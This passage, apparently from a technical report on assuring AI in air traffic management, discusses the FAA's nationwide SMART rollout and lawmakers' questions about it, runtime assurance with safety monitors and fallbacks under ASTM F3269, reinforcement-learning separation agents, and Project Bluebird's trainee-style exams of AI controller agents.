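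By then, according to the FAA, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each flight was 10 minutes shorter and used almost 80 gallons less fuel. Those figures imply totals of 30 hours of flying time and about 14,000 gallons. If the averages are right, the recommendations helped the rerouted flights. But SMART helped reroute an average of only three to four flights a day, and the published figures do not show how many recommendations people rejected or how the reroutes affected other traffic.

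They also do not measure safety. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused an overload or any other hazard, treating them as independent trials would show with 95 percent confidence only that the hazard rate is below about one in 60. The true rate could be far lower, but 180 reroutes are too few to show it. The FAA would need evidence from the many other forecasts SMART made, including those that led to no reroute, and from replays of past days with severe weather.

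An autumn trial is also a limited test of a tool that has to predict congestion from weather. A trial from late September to early November misses most winter storms and the summer thunderstorms that cause many of the worst reroutes in the eastern United States. Even the full 90 days would have missed the summer. The expansion will help people learn how SMART performs in more kinds of airspace and weather, but they will already be relying on it when it is first used in some of those conditions.

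One defence of the faster schedule is that the FAA did expand in stages, and each further week of waiting would have given up time and fuel savings. If an advisory tool can do little harm, a long trial brings little benefit, and the evaluation could also continue during nationwide use. But the FAA itself argues for small steps because each one supplies experience for the next, so it should be able to explain what it had already learned that made the remaining 40 days of the planned evaluation unnecessary. In its announcement, the agency reported savings but did not explain this.

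### The lawmakers' questions

Congressional concern began before the expansion. On 2 October, Graham reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) that a conversation with Bedford had partly reassured Representative Don Beyer of Virginia. A week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff.

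In their letter of 9 October, the lawmakers asked detailed questions about the FAA's internal process, including whether an official had made a formal in-service decision, and on what basis. They asked for the signed safety risk management document, if one existed, and whether the agency had skipped or shortened any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked about the AI models in SMART, their accuracy, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. Citing research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, they asked how staff could override a recommendation and whether anyone would record the override.

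Several of these questions have short factual answers, such as whether managers signed a safety document. If they did, releasing it would show what hazards the panel considered and what controls it relied on, and might show that the FAA did careful work that its public statements leave out. The lack of such a document would be serious even if SMART had performed perfectly so far.

The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The lawmakers had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch a few days beforehand or not at all. If this is right, it weakens the part of the safety argument that depends on people. Controllers know which sectors become difficult at lower traffic counts than the official limits suggest. Staff who have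 never seen the tool fail in training are also less likely to recognise a failure in operation.

The lawmakers also raised a legal question about memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum presumes that AI in traffic control systems is "high-impact". An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review and train its operators adequately. The agency can decide that a particular system is not high-impact, or waive a requirement, but it must put either decision in writing.

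Whether SMART is high-impact depends partly on how closely its output determines decisions that affect safety. The FAA could argue that SMART plans traffic but does not control it, and that people make every decision. But the category's name fits a tool used by an air traffic control agency fairly well, and the FAA says in its fact sheet that controllers keep aircraft separated and that "SMART helps them do that." If reviewers nearly always accept a recommendation, it could also be the main basis for a decision in practice. The lawmakers asked for documents showing either that the FAA had met the requirements or that it had formally decided they did not apply.

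M-25-21 would fill part of the gap that the aircraft roadmap leaves, because it applies to the FAA as a user of AI. But its requirements are general. An agency could comply with the wording by testing a forecast on many ordinary days, yet learn little about the rare days when a bad forecast would overload a sector. An independent reviewer with air traffic experience would have to ask for tests on those rare days.

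### Replies, outages and the pending audit

The lawmakers asked for answers by 19 October. The announcement of 10 November did not address their questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote again. They had still received no "substantive information" that the FAA had properly validated the system, according to Ryan (2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked what data the agency had used for validation, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. They asked for a reply by 30 November, and the FAA does not appear to have published one.

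The second letter also asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure had led the FAA to hold departures nationwide. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Because of that separation, a fault in SMART should not corrupt a controller's radar display or flight data.

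An outage can still cause trouble because people rely on the tool. If SMART stops working early in the day, planners can return to their previous methods, but if it stops after they have arranged the afternoon's traffic around its forecasts, they may have to rebuild the plan quickly while storms are moving. The fallback will also change as Flow Management Data and Services takes over at the command center. The FAA can keep the old methods available only if the older data remain accessible and staff keep practising those methods.

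House Democrats had already requested an audit in October. BigGo Finance says they sent the request to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Such audits usually take many months, so any findings would probably arrive long after controllers in every centre had begun working with traffic that SMART helped plan. The FAA's own evaluation should produce results sooner if the agency keeps to the original 90 days, but it has not said publicly what measurements would count as success or what result would lead it to withdraw the system.

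## Runtime assurance: limit the component while it operates

The FAA's case for SMART rests partly on safeguards outside the tool. People review its recommendations, and separate systems still keep aircraft apart if a plan goes wrong. Runtime assurance builds that kind of protection into the design. Engineers put a monitor and a trusted fallback around a less trusted component, then show that the monitor will detect danger and hand over to the fallback in time. If they succeed, they don't have to prove that the learned component is always right, because the system stays safe even when the component makes a mistake.

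*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, states outright that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture stops this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would prove mathematically that the architecture limits the system to safe behaviour. This proof is much easier than one about a neural network, because the monitor and the switch can be short conventional programs.

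The approach works well on aircraft when a simple action, such as pulling up, removes the danger. Air traffic control rarely has such an action, and there is often little time to take it.

### Simplex and the ASTM standard

The idea comes from control engineering. As Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and others named it the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller normally runs the system, but a simpler and thoroughly verified controller takes over when the first drives the system towards danger. The simpler controller can be slow or inefficient because it only has to keep the system safe.

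The standards body ASTM International first published this approach as a standard in 2017. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, mainly concerns drones, but ASTM says it may also suit ground systems. It uses the term "complex function" for anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including learned components and parts bought from the car industry. Four assured parts surround the complex function.

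| Part | What it does | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work in normal conditions | Little formal evidence, though runtime assurance should not excuse poor design |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and fallback use them | It catches invalid values and checks measurements for consistency |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the whole system, or both | It detects behaviour that will take the system out of its safe state, and selects a suitable fallback |
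| Switch | Connects one source to the rest of the system | It accepts commands only from the monitor, and exactly one source is always connected |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Supplies a safe alternative output | Its output is ready when needed and keeps the system within bounds |

The developer sets two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of acceptable behaviour, and the system has failed if it crosses it. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where the monitor activates the fallback. The gap between them must leave time to detect the problem, start the fallback and complete the recovery manoeuvre. If the fallback cannot keep the system inside the outer limit, runtime assurance has failed. After a trigger, the system may return to normal and reconnect the complex function, or it may stay on the fallback indefinitely, which is safe but less efficient.

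The developer also has to calculate where the protection works. ASTM calls this coverage and defines it as

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

where each $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of conditions in which a particular fallback can keep the system safe, and each $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which a particular monitor can detect misbehaviour. A condition is covered only if at least one monitor and one fallback both work there. ASTM requires the developer to restrict the system to covered conditions. If there is a gap, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the developer must build another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation in the gap.

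Runtime assurance therefore shifts the burden of proof to the monitor and the other protective parts. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, write that these parts need the same assurance level as the job that the complex function performs. A critical job still needs evidence of the highest grade, but engineers can gather it for code they can trace to requirements.

This arrangement would also help with retraining. ASTM intends it to let developers upgrade the complex function without redoing much of the approval. A provider could retrain its climb predictor every season without changing the monitor or fallback, but it would still have to check that the new version did not trip the monitor far more often than the old one.

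ASTM's worked example is automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fielded on F-16s. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact with the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. The right manoeuvre is easier to choose here than in a conflict between aircraft, because terrain does not move and climbing is nearly always the right response to it.

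### Four kinds of monitor

Engineers can monitor a learned component in four main ways, and EASA's Issue 02 has objectives for all of them. The last column shows how each method applies to the heavy aircraft whose climb the network overestimates on a hot day.

| The monitor checks | EASA objective | Would it catch the slow climb? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether inputs are within the limits of the ODD | EXP-05 | No, unless the ODD has a joint limit for weight and temperature |
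| Whether inputs resemble the training data | EXP-05 | Perhaps, if the inputs include a stand-in for weight |
| How uncertain the model is | EXP-04 and EXP-07 | Perhaps, if the model's uncertainty rises for rare climbs |
| Whether the output is unsafe or implausible | EXP-06 | Yes, once radar has measured enough of the climb |

The ODD limits are the easiest to check. The program compares the aircraft type, altitude and temperature with a list of permitted values. It would immediately reject a new aircraft type that the developer had excluded, but it cannot detect that a permitted input is rare.

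A check for unfamiliar inputs addresses that gap. EASA asks the applicant to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, likewise distinguish supervising the operating conditions from comparing them with the training distribution. For the climb model, a program might measure how far each new flight is from the nearest flights in the training data and raise an alert when that distance exceeds a set limit. The reliability of such detectors is disputed.

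The model can also estimate its own uncertainty. EASA asks for an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurement or a calculation of uncertainty, and for a monitor that checks whether confidence stays at the specified level. A developer could train five networks on the same records and compare their predictions. If their predictions for the same climb range from 1,900 to 2,600 feet per minute, the tool should not rely on any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all five may have learned the same wrong pattern from the same gap in the records.

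Output checks come closest to measuring the danger itself. A plausibility check rejects a climb rate of 9,000 feet per minute for an airliner, whatever caused the network to produce it, but would accept the mistaken 2,500. Comparison with radar would expose that error, but only after the aircraft has been climbing for a while. A sensible design would combine checks, because the earliest ones are indirect and the most direct one works late.

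EASA also wants the results of this monitoring recorded. When inputs fall outside the ODD, it expects the surrounding system or the conventional part of the learned component to take over from the model and deliver a safe output. When inputs fall outside the whole system's wider operational domain, EASA accepts that the intended function cannot continue and expects alerts and procedures instead.

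### How much credit an authority would give

ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during development. EASA treats this kind of architectural protection as a supplement to learning assurance, for objectives that the applicant can only partly meet.

Suppose the hazard assessment puts a conflict-detection function at SWAL 2, above EASA's ceiling on assurance levels. The provider adds a conventional monitor and fallback, both developed to SWAL 2, and argues that the network now needs only SWAL 3 because its errors can no longer reach the controller unchecked. EASA's ban on lowering the level of items inside a learned component does not settle whether this argument is acceptable, because the argument concerns the level of the component as a whole.

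The provider's argument seems legitimate if the monitor and fallback cover the network's errors. If they cover only easily detected errors, the provider has used them to avoid the ceiling while leaving the most dangerous errors in place. An authority should therefore ask for the coverage calculation before it discusses the level.

EASA's 2026 draft gives this kind of protection a larger role. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". The draft's section on risk mitigation now concentrates on automation with little or no direct human oversight. The independent system that could replace a human overseer at Level 3 would, in effect, be a safety monitor, and its developers would have to give it a fallback that works without a controller.

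### A fallback for the climb predictor

The climb predictor looks like an easy case, because the monitor can check it against radar measurements and the system can fall back on the old table. An input manager could also catch the earlier mix-up of Celsius and kelvin, because 290 degrees Celsius is far outside the range of air temperatures at any airport.

In the earlier example, the network predicted a climb of 2,500 feet per minute, but the aircraft climbed at 2,000. After 36 seconds, it was 300 feet below its predicted altitude. A monitor set to trigger at that difference would act with almost four and a half minutes left before the two aircraft crossed, which is ample time. If the aircraft instead climbed as predicted to 27,000 feet and then slowed to 1,500 feet per minute, the same monitor would trigger with less than two minutes left.

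However, switching to the table may not help, because the table also ignores weight. It might give a typical rate of 2,400 feet per minute. The tool would then predict that the departing aircraft will cross 2,000 feet above the other, and it would still show no conflict. A familiar, fully traceable fallback can be wrong in the same conditions as the network. In ASTM's terms, those conditions lie outside the fallback's coverage.

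A better fallback would use the climb rate on radar, which correctly puts both aircraft at 30,000 feet. Another would assume a wide range of climb rates, say 1,500 to 3,000 feet per minute, and flag a conflict if any rate in the range produces one. This is safer than either prediction, but it will flag many pairs that would have passed safely. Controllers can tolerate that for a few unusual flights, but not if the monitor triggers for every departure on a hot afternoon and the tool warns about nearly everything.

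### Existing functions as monitors

Control centres already have functions that monitor traffic for problems. Developers may want to use these instead of building new ones, and three are obvious candidates.

| Function | What it checks | Value as a monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance monitoring | Whether an aircraft follows its cleared route and level | Detects that traffic no longer matches the plan | An aircraft can conform perfectly to a bad instruction |
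| Medium-term conflict detection | Whether predicted paths come too close, typically up to about 20 minutes ahead | Can test a proposed instruction before anyone sends it | Depends on trajectory prediction |
| Short-term conflict alert | Whether aircraft on current radar tracks will soon lose separation, typically within about two minutes | Does not need the learned component's predictions | Leaves little time to act |

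Of the three functions, medium-term conflict detection is the most useful for a learned tool that proposes instructions. The system could check each proposal against all nearby traffic and block any that would create a conflict. This prevents an error from reaching an aircraft, whereas the other two functions mostly detect its consequences. But the check is only independent if the conflict detector has its own source of trajectories. If both tools use the same learned climb predictor, the detector will miss conflicts hidden by that predictor's errors.

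All three functions only warn, so none can serve as the fallback without someone or something else to separate the aircraft. ASTM permits a human to be the recovery function, and in today's control rooms that would be the controller. A conventional program that calculates new headings or levels could fill this role instead, but the developer would have to assure it to the level the separation task requires.

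Another drawback of using short-term conflict alert as the monitor is that the centre already relies on it. In an invented example, 10,000 pairs of aircraft a year would lose separation if nobody acted. Controllers and their tools deal with all but ten, and short-term conflict alert leads to a timely correction in nine of those, leaving one loss of separation. A new learned tool then causes controllers to miss 40 pairs. The alert leads to timely corrections for 36 of them, and the other four lose separation.

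The manufacturer could truthfully report that a conventional monitor catches 90 percent of the tool's dangerous errors, but the old safety case already counted that protection. Counting it again as a new protection for the tool hides a fourfold increase in losses of separation. The provider should either show that the tool is safe enough before the alert acts, or recalculate the whole chain with the alert counted once. If the tool needs a monitor to reach the required level of safety, the developer has to add a separate one and keep the safety net as a backup.

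### How early the alert must come

Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If an alert sounds when they are 30 miles apart, two minutes before they would meet, they will lose the required 5 miles of horizontal separation after 100 seconds. By then, they must have 1,000 feet of vertical separation instead.

The times below are illustrative, except for the 12-second interval between en-route radar updates, which comes from *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021). The controller is already watching the sector.

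| Step | Time for the step | Total time | Distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radar updates confirm the problem | 24 s | 24 s | 24 nautical miles |
| The controller notices and chooses a solution | 25 s | 49 s | 17.75 |
| The controller gives the instruction and the crew reads it back | 12 s | 61 s | 14.75 |
| The crew responds and the aircraft starts to climb | 15 s | 76 s | 11 |
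| The aircraft climbs 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute | 40 s | 116 s | 1 |

The aircraft would come within 5 miles of each other with 600 feet of vertical separation. They would probably not collide, but this is a loss of separation even though the monitor worked correctly and the controller and crew did their jobs. Confirming the alert faster or instructing both crews could save the 16 seconds needed. There is very little time to spare for a misheard call or a busy frequency.

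The alert must come at a distance of $d = s + vt$, where $s$ is the separation minimum, $v$ is the closing speed and $t$ is the total time for the recovery. For the attentive controller, $t$ is 116 seconds and $d$ is 34 nautical miles. If a learned tool had been separating the traffic and the controller needed three minutes to understand the situation and choose a solution, $t$ would rise to 271 seconds and $d$ to about 73 nautical miles, nearly five minutes before the aircraft would meet. Human-factors evidence is needed to establish how long controllers take, but every extra minute adds 15 nautical miles in this geometry.

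Short-term conflict alert cannot provide a five-minute warning. Medium-term conflict detection can, but it has to predict further ahead. An error of 500 feet per minute in a climb rate puts the predicted altitude off by 1,000 feet after two minutes and 2,500 feet after five. To avoid missing real conflicts, the medium-term monitor must allow for a wider range of paths, so it will produce more false alarms. The longer a takeover takes, the earlier the alert must come and the more it depends on the kind of prediction that the learned component was supposed to improve.

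The threshold also has to change with the traffic. When one aircraft overtakes another at a closing speed of 60 knots, the same 271-second recovery needs an alert at less than 10 miles. A fixed threshold of 73 miles would trigger alerts across much of the sector. ASTM allows thresholds that change during operation, but warns that they can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

### Trials on aircraft

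Most practical experience with runtime assurance comes from flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe work in NASA's Traveler project, at the Armstrong Flight Research Center, on an architecture that places several monitors around an autonomous aircraft's functions. The work raised two questions that would matter equally in ATM, namely how much to reassess after a change to the complex function and which monitor should prevail when monitors recommend different actions. A follow-up paper in 2020 proposed choosing between the monitors according to risk. The ASTM revision drew on this work and now requires an "arbitrator" to settle conflicts between monitors.

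The same account describes three other examples. An experimental aircraft flew for about two decades with an adaptive neural network controller and a safety pilot who could take over. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy, a feasibility study for low-altitude cargo drones, uses runtime assurance as a geofence. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. An FAA specialist contributed a design for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. The design has an automatic fallback, and the pilot serves as a second one.

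These cases support the claim that a system can contain an untrusted control component and still have a dependable fallback. The fallbacks are to pull up, end the flight, or have a pilot take over a single aircraft. The cases provide little evidence about handing a dozen aircraft to an air traffic controller at once.

### Safety modules for learned separation

Researchers have used simulation to test a system closer to the ATM problem. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) proposes giving each aircraft a reinforcement-learning agent that issues speed advice to keep it away from other aircraft along routes and at crossings. Guo and colleagues then added a safety module that works while the agent operates and needs no retraining.

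In their setup, each agent chooses to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate at each 12-second radar update. During training, it receives the largest penalty when another aircraft comes within 3 nautical miles, a smaller one when an aircraft is 3 to 10 nautical miles away, and a penalty for changing speed. The researchers trained the agents in one simple simulated sector, then tested them in three more complex ones with different routes and crossings. They reported averages over 50 runs.

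The module makes five copies of the network's inputs and adds random noise to each to simulate sensor and communication errors. It runs the same network five times on each copy, with randomly chosen units switched off each time. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, estimates the model's uncertainty. The module then draws one action from each copy's results and selects the final action by majority vote among the five. Guo and colleagues also tested the noise and the dropout separately.

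The scores below are the average number of aircraft that left the sector without a conflict. The top score of 30.00 implies that each run had 30 aircraft.

| Test sector | Agent alone | Noise only | Dropout only | Both | Agent alone, dense traffic | Both, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 | 22.60 | 26.40 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 | 18.80 | 29.20 |
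| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 | 20.87 | 24.40 |

The gains are large, especially in dense traffic. In sector C, where the agent had never trained, the average number of aircraft in conflict fell from 11.2 per run to 0.8. Combining the two techniques never gave the best result, so adding protection does not always increase safety. Even with the full module, about one aircraft in six in sector D still had a conflict under normal traffic.

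Even the perfect score is weak evidence by aviation standards. If all 50 runs were free of conflicts, the true conflict rate could be as high as one run in 17, at 95 percent confidence. The simulation also left out altitude, so the agents could not use the vertical separation that controllers rely on.

The module is not runtime assurance in the Simplex sense. It has no independent monitor, no threshold and no trusted fallback, because every vote comes from the same network. Voting can correct an error caused by noise or a borderline input, but if the network has consistently learned the wrong response to a situation, the vote will probably confirm that response. A designer could use a close vote as a trigger, since disagreement is a sign of uncertainty, but would still need a separate program or person to take over.

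A later paper, *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023), reports a tenfold increase in training throughput for such agents, in this case meant for future air taxi and drone traffic. Faster training makes a stable, independent guard more attractive, since a developer could soon have more versions of the agent than anyone could fully verify.

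### When the sector is full

A fallback needs a safe state to reach, and a busy sector may not have one. Airliners cannot stop and wait where their paths cross. Turning one away from a conflict may put it in the path of a third aircraft, and correcting that may affect a fourth. As traffic grows, the fallback can resolve fewer situations, while the learned component has more chances to go wrong.

This limits the benefit that a provider can claim. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft alone and a learned separation tool allows the sector to accept 20. If the tool fails with 20 aircraft in the sector, the controller cannot serve as the fallback, however quickly the monitor reacts. ASTM's rule on coverage would require the provider to keep traffic at 15 or find a fallback that can handle 20. The provider can still gain from better routes and a lower workload, but not from capacity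 that depends on the tool never failing.

One possible answer is to prepare the safe state in advance. The system could accept an instruction from the learned tool only if all aircraft would stay separated for ten minutes with no further instructions. If the tool failed, the controller would take over traffic that was safe for ten minutes, which makes a sudden takeover manageable. A conventional program can check this condition. However, the condition would rule out some efficient plans that rely on a correction five minutes later, and the check would be only as reliable as the predicted trajectories, many of which weather can invalidate at once.

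### When the monitor and the component fail together

The arithmetic of runtime assurance is attractive if failures are independent. Say the learned component makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000 and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 100. Together they would let through one case in 100,000. But the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{error and miss}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

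and the last term concerns the particular errors that the component makes, which may be unusually hard to detect. If the monitor misses 30 percent of those, the combined rate is three in 10,000, thirty times worse than the first estimate.

In a control centre, the monitor and the learned component can fail together in many ways. They may use the same radar tracks, flight plans or weather forecast. Their developers may have tested both on the same recorded traffic, so if it lacks certain hot days, neither was tested on them. EASA asks applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated. The developer should therefore test the monitor on the component's actual mistakes, including rare ones found by deliberate searching, rather than rely on the monitor's average performance.

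A check on the component's output benefits more from different inputs than from different code. Radar measurements can reveal a bad climb prediction because they come from the aircraft's movement. A second program, even one written by another company, will miss the error if it reads the same faulty temperature.

### False alarms and switching back

An overly sensitive monitor can make a good component useless. With 1,000 climbs a day and the earlier dangerous error rate of 0.3 percent, a monitor that catches 95 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good predictions will produce about three correct alarms and 20 false ones a day. If each alarm replaces a prediction with a cautious range without interrupting the controller, the false alarms reduce efficiency somewhat. If each alarm interrupts a controller, about seven in eight interruptions will be unnecessary.

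ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification and preventing "chattering", its term for frequent switching between the complex function and the fallback. Suppose the monitor switches to the fallback when an aircraft's climb differs from the prediction by 300 feet, and switches back as soon as the difference falls to 299 feet. Small changes in the radar data could then make a conflict warning appear and disappear every few seconds. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for switching back. For example, the tool might return to the network only after the difference has stayed below 150 feet for a minute.

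Switching back is riskier for a tool that issues instructions. The learned agent may have slowed one aircraft so that another can cross ahead of it. If the fallback takes over and speeds up the first aircraft before the other has crossed, the sequence may be dangerous even if each plan is safe on its own. ASTM requires developers to prevent harmful transients when control passes from one source to another. In ATM, each fallback must therefore start from the instructions crews are already following, and finish or safely cancel them before the learned agent resumes control.

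## Examining an AI agent as a trainee controller is examined

Runtime assurance guards against an agent's mistakes but does not show whether the agent can do the job well. Air traffic control already has a way to judge an AI agent that does a controller's work, choosing headings and levels for aircraft. Trainee controllers handle simulated traffic while instructors watch, and those who fall short do not progress. Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested AI agents with a version of this exam. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes the aim as developing "competent 'AI agents'" that have learnt about real traffic.

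*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) argues that five decades of research have brought automated control no closer to operation partly because researchers simplify the task to suit their methods. The speed-control agents in the previous section are an example, since they worked in a simulation without altitude. The trainee exam avoids this simplification because instructors built it around the real job, from objectives set in UK law. Instructors can also judge things that nobody has managed to quantify, such as whether a turn leaves enough margin if the pilot responds late.

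An agent can practise far more in simulation than any person could. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simulator runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. An agent could therefore control 1,200 hours of traffic in a day, whereas a trainee on the NATS course completes about 30 practice exercises in five months.

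### A digital twin of London's airspace

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers build from a real system's data and check against it. Bluebird's twin covers the high-altitude airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 sectors. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions recorded about every six seconds.

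The twin can replay a past day while an agent controls one sector. Aircraft follow their recorded tracks until they enter the agent's sector, where they follow its instructions. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the "true" wind that the aircraft fly through. A simple simulated pilot obeys each instruction after a realistic delay.

Making the aircraft move realistically is harder. EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, BADA, gives one climb or descent profile for each aircraft type in given conditions. The Bluebird researchers kept BADA's energy equations but replaced its fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn from a statistical model of recorded flights. Two simulated aircraft of the same type then climb differently, as real ones do, but both still satisfy the energy equations. The twin itself therefore contains a learned component, which needs checking like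 any other.

The published checks on real traffic concentrate on descending Boeing 737-800s. The 737-800 is the most common type in this airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The researchers started the twin from recorded positions and instructions for a week in July 2019, then compared its most likely descents with the real ones. Its descent rates were wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for BADA. The researchers also compared the spread of simulated descents with that of real flights kept out of training. The share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points at the point of greatest disagreement.

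Pepper and colleagues call this good agreement, though no regulator has yet set a threshold for such figures. The average error of 566 feet per minute is much smaller than BADA's, but larger than the error that hid a conflict in the climb example. That doesn't disqualify the twin, because coping with uncertain climbs and descents is part of the job. But the twin has to reproduce how often unusually slow and fast climbs and descents occur, which an average error cannot show.

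In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out a structured argument that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses. They do not yet claim to have proved this, and they leave out safety because the twin is a research tool. The twin models only en-route airspace in detail, and someone has to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand.

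### The agents that took the exam

Bluebird has developed five mature agents, but only two have taken the exam in the published trials. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set is meant to shorten routes and increase time at cruising level. Falcon plans each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels. An optimisation program repeatedly varies these plans to find ones that are safe and efficient and that deliver each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level.

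Neither of these is a learned component. Bluebird also trains agents by reinforcement learning, and a case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes one. The agent is a small neural network rewarded for keeping aircraft apart and close to their planned routes, and for not issuing too many instructions. For discussion, the case study presents a hypothetical scenario in which this agent has passed the exam and started a trial with live traffic.

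### Machine Basic Training

New NATS trainees begin with a five-month "Basic" course in an invented sector called Medway. They practise on one set of exercises and take their exam on another, unseen set. Those who pass go on to advanced training, so even a human who passes is still far from ready to control traffic alone.

Bluebird's researchers spent a year adapting the course for software, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. The adapted course, Machine Basic Training, grades safety, planning, controlling (the technique of instructing aircraft) and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It does not grade communication or human factors, the category that covers how trainees recover from mistakes. Agents send instructions as data instead of speaking, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance. The researchers can also switch off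 the wind for an agent that cannot handle it.

The aircraft also have to move as they do in the college's simulator, or a conflict the instructors planned could disappear. To check this, the researchers replayed the instructions from 46 trainee runs of the three exam exercises. Instructors had advised that differences of up to 500 feet vertically or 2.5 nautical miles horizontally were unlikely to change the conflicts. Depending on the exercise, between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the rest individually.

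Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches and writes a report on each run, scoring every competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can excuse an isolated slip but will usually fail an agent that repeats one.

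This kind of examination relies on the instructors' judgement, which the researchers tested on 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. That is far better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, but two instructors could still disagree about the same run.

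### No agent has passed

Carvell and colleagues report two rounds of exams. In this table, a pass is a satisfactory grade from the assessor and a fail is an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

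In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the service providers' trade body, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says that passing was not the aim of the first round. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exercise in real time, and this weakened its long-term planning. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the agent's design sound. He may be right, but an agent must also be fast enough for live traffic.

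Both agents failed on safety because they did not *ensure* separation, although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation by either. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. An agent might clear it to its final level straight away because the two should pass eight miles apart. A well-taught trainee would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they had passed, so that the plan stayed safe even if the pilot responded late or the controller could give no further instructions. The assessor counted six failures of this kind by Hawk, plus one unsafe instruction.

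This strongly supports using human examiners, because a simulator that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score. A controller would also find it easier to take over traffic from a failed agent if the traffic had been kept to this standard.

Hawk's improvement is harder to interpret. In January, three aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to have that aircraft circle while it descended. The developers rewrote some of the rules, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. The researchers describe only three exam exercises, so the second round probably reused them. If so, the August grades have the weakness of any reused test set, because the developers had already read an assessor's comments on those exercises. Hawk still lacks the competency that an approval would depend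 on most, although Pepper and colleagues describe it as close to passing, which is true by the number of competencies.

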